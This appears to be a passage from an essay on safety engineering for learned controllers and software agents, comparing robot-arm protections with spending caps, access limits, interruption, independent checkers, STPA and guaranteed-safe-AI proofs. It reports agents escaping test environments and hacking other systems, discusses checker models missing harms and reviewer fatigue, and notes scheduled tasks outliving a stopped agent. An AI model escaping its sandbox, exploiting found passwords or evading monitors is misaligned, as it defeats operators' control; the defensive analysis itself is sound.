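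Later projects have used much the same approach elsewhere. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. In *Simulator-Based Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Optimization*, Meta (2024) reported that a pilot had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. For *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller only on past operating data. It saved 14% to 21% of energy in a working data centre and broke no safety constraint in 2,000 hours of experiments. That is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is too short to rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of about one violation a month.

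The fallback in these systems works only if the old controller takes over while the system is still in a state it can manage. Suppose the servers tolerate air at up to 32 °C, a standby chiller takes three minutes to start, and the hall warms by 1 °C a minute until then. If the learned controller keeps the hall at 27 °C, the temperature peaks at 30 °C after a handover. If it has learned to save energy by running the hall at 30 °C, the temperature reaches 33 °C before the chiller starts. The operators therefore have to set the upper bound at 29 °C or lower, for the same reason that an integrator makes the packing arm keep its distance.

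In learned control of cooling, switching off can't be assumed to be safe, but harm still has a physical measure. Operators know what temperature their equipment can take and roughly how fast the hall warms up, and minutes pass between one action and the next. Agents that act through software have neither a physical measure of harm nor this much time between actions.

### What corresponds to a force limit in software

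A *software agent* is a program that pursues a goal by using other software. Developers now usually build these agents around a large language model and train them partly with reinforcement learning. Suppose the company with the packing bench uses such an agent to buy boxes. The agent reads the stock database, writes to suppliers and pays invoices. It can spend the company's money, reveal customers' addresses or delete records, although it can't bruise anyone's hand as a robot can.

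Each protection for the robot arm has a rough counterpart for this agent.

| Protection for the arm | Counterpart for the agent | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | Cap on effect, such as a daily spending limit | There is no pain threshold from which to derive the cap |
| Separation distance | Restricted access to accounts, files and networks | There is no stopping distance, because access can change in a single step |
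| Protective stop | Interruption, such as ending the program and cancelling its passwords | The stop cannot undo what the agent has already done |
| Safety-rated monitor | Independent check of each action | There is no closed list of hazards to check for |

**Caps on effect** work best where harm adds up in a countable unit. A limit of €500 per order is weak because 40 orders could still cost €20,000, but a limit of €500 per day holds however the agent divides its purchases. Emails are harder to cap because a single message could contain the whole customer list. ISO was able to base its limits on pain thresholds, but no experiment could find a harmless amount of leaked data, since the harm depends on whose data it is and who reads it. A cap of 50 emails a day is still useful, but the number has to come from judgement.

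**Restricted access** is probably the strongest of the four, because an agent can't copy the customer database without its password, whatever the agent has learned. The weakness is that an agent can gain access suddenly. A worker approaching the arm at 1.6 m/s passes through every distance on the way, which gives the scanner time to act, but an agent that finds a forgotten password in a file goes from no access to full access at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed actual cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

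Interruption stops the agent from starting anything new. If the agent sends five emails a second and an operator needs 30 s to notice a problem and react, 150 emails will have gone out. The company can reduce that number by limiting how fast the agent sends emails. It can also hold every message for ten minutes before sending it, which gives the operator time to react, much as a stopping distance gives a robot room to brake. The delay matters little when the agent is ordering boxes, but it would make the agent useless for tasks that need an immediate reply. The packing arm's energy limits the harm it can do while braking, but nothing comparable limits the harm a single email can do.

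An interruption can also leave work half finished. If the agent has reserved 5,000 boxes with a new supplier but not yet cancelled the old order, stopping it leaves the company with both orders. Databases can avoid this by grouping changes so that either all of them happen or none does, but that protection doesn't cover orders placed with other companies. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points and comparing the result to the approved exit plan. The same test would suit a purchasing agent, as long as the suppliers are simulated.

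Some developers also want the model itself to cooperate with a stop. Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 requires its models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. This is a useful precaution, but it is learned, like a packing policy's tendency to slow down near people. The arm's contactors cut the power whatever the policy has learned. The closest equivalent for a software agent is for someone other than the agent to control the computer it runs on and the passwords it uses. Even then, a task the agent has scheduled on another company's server may keep running after the agent is stopped.

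An independent check is the hardest safeguard to make work for a software agent. A safety scanner only has to detect an object of a certain size, but a program that checks emails has to recognise whether a polite question to a supplier gives away a trade secret. If the checker is another language model with similar training, it may miss the same things the agent does.

A cautious checker produces many false alarms. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the checker wrongly stops 1% of them, somebody has to review 100 harmless actions. At five minutes each, the reviews take more than eight hours, and people who do them every day will be tempted to approve everything without reading it.

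This is worse when no one can list all the ways a system could cause harm. The packing arm can crush, trap, cut or throw, and an integrator can work through the hazards its hardware allows. The purchasing agent can ask other people to do things, so its hardware puts almost no limit on the kinds of harm it could cause.

### Does robot safety offer the right model at all?

Researchers in *system safety*, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft, missiles and nuclear plants, would object that this comparison takes the protections one at a time, while many accidents come from the way working parts interact. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues this at length. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that a sensor registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and the software treated this signal as a landing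 and shut down the engines about 40 m above the ground, a few seconds too early. The sensor and the software both did what their designers had specified.

Leveson's method, *STPA*, therefore does not begin with a list of components that might fail. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could lead to harm. There are four ways to consider. Applied to the command that stops the purchasing agent, they would include these:

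- **Nobody gives the command when it is needed.** The agent goes on paying a forged invoice.
- **Somebody gives it when it does harm.** The agent was in the middle of recalling a faulty batch.
- **The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The operator cancels the agent's passwords before it can withdraw an order.
- **The stop ends too soon or lasts too long.** The agent stays off all weekend and the packing bench runs out of boxes.

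This method finds hazards better than checking each safeguard separately, in software as well as in machines. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that safety depends on the people, organisations and rules around a model, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. For example, the purchasing agent's daily limit protects the company only if an accountant notices when somebody raises it.

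In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers often treat safety as a matter of whether a model follows human intentions or values, whereas safety engineers ask whether a system could cause harm in a defined setting. She proposes borrowing the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Under ISO 10218, these conditions take little extra work to define because an application consists of a particular arm, gripper, task and workplace. For a general-purpose model, someone has to define them explicitly because the model isn't tied to a particular task or setting.

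*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees. This approach needs a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Thumm and Althoff's shield is a small working example. Its model includes a person who moves at up to 2 m/s, its specification forbids the arm from reaching that person while moving, and its verifier checks every step.

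One objection from system safety is that such a proof covers only what the model contains. Engineers could have proved that the Mars lander's software shut down the engines whenever the sensor registered a landing. For the purchasing agent, the world model would have to include how suppliers react to emails, and people's reactions have no known upper bound, unlike the speed of a hand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building adequate world models and specifications is difficult, but they expect that AI could help and that a cautious model with wide margins may be enough for many purposes.

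Supporters of guarantees can fairly reply that STPA depends on the analysts' imagination and produces a list of requirements rather than a probability. A team that has never seen an agent use a forgotten password may not think to ask about one. A proof that the agent's computer cannot connect to the customer database covers every password the agent might find, including those nobody on the team has thought of.

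The disagreement is greatest for agents with broad access and loosely defined tasks. For the purchasing agent, the two approaches can be combined fairly well. The company can use a hazard analysis to decide which accounts the agent should never reach and how much it may spend, then ask for proofs that the software enforcing those limits has no gaps. These limits would not cover the content of the agent's emails. Nobody can yet specify what makes an email harmless, but the company could let the agent fill in only the quantity and delivery date on a standard order form.
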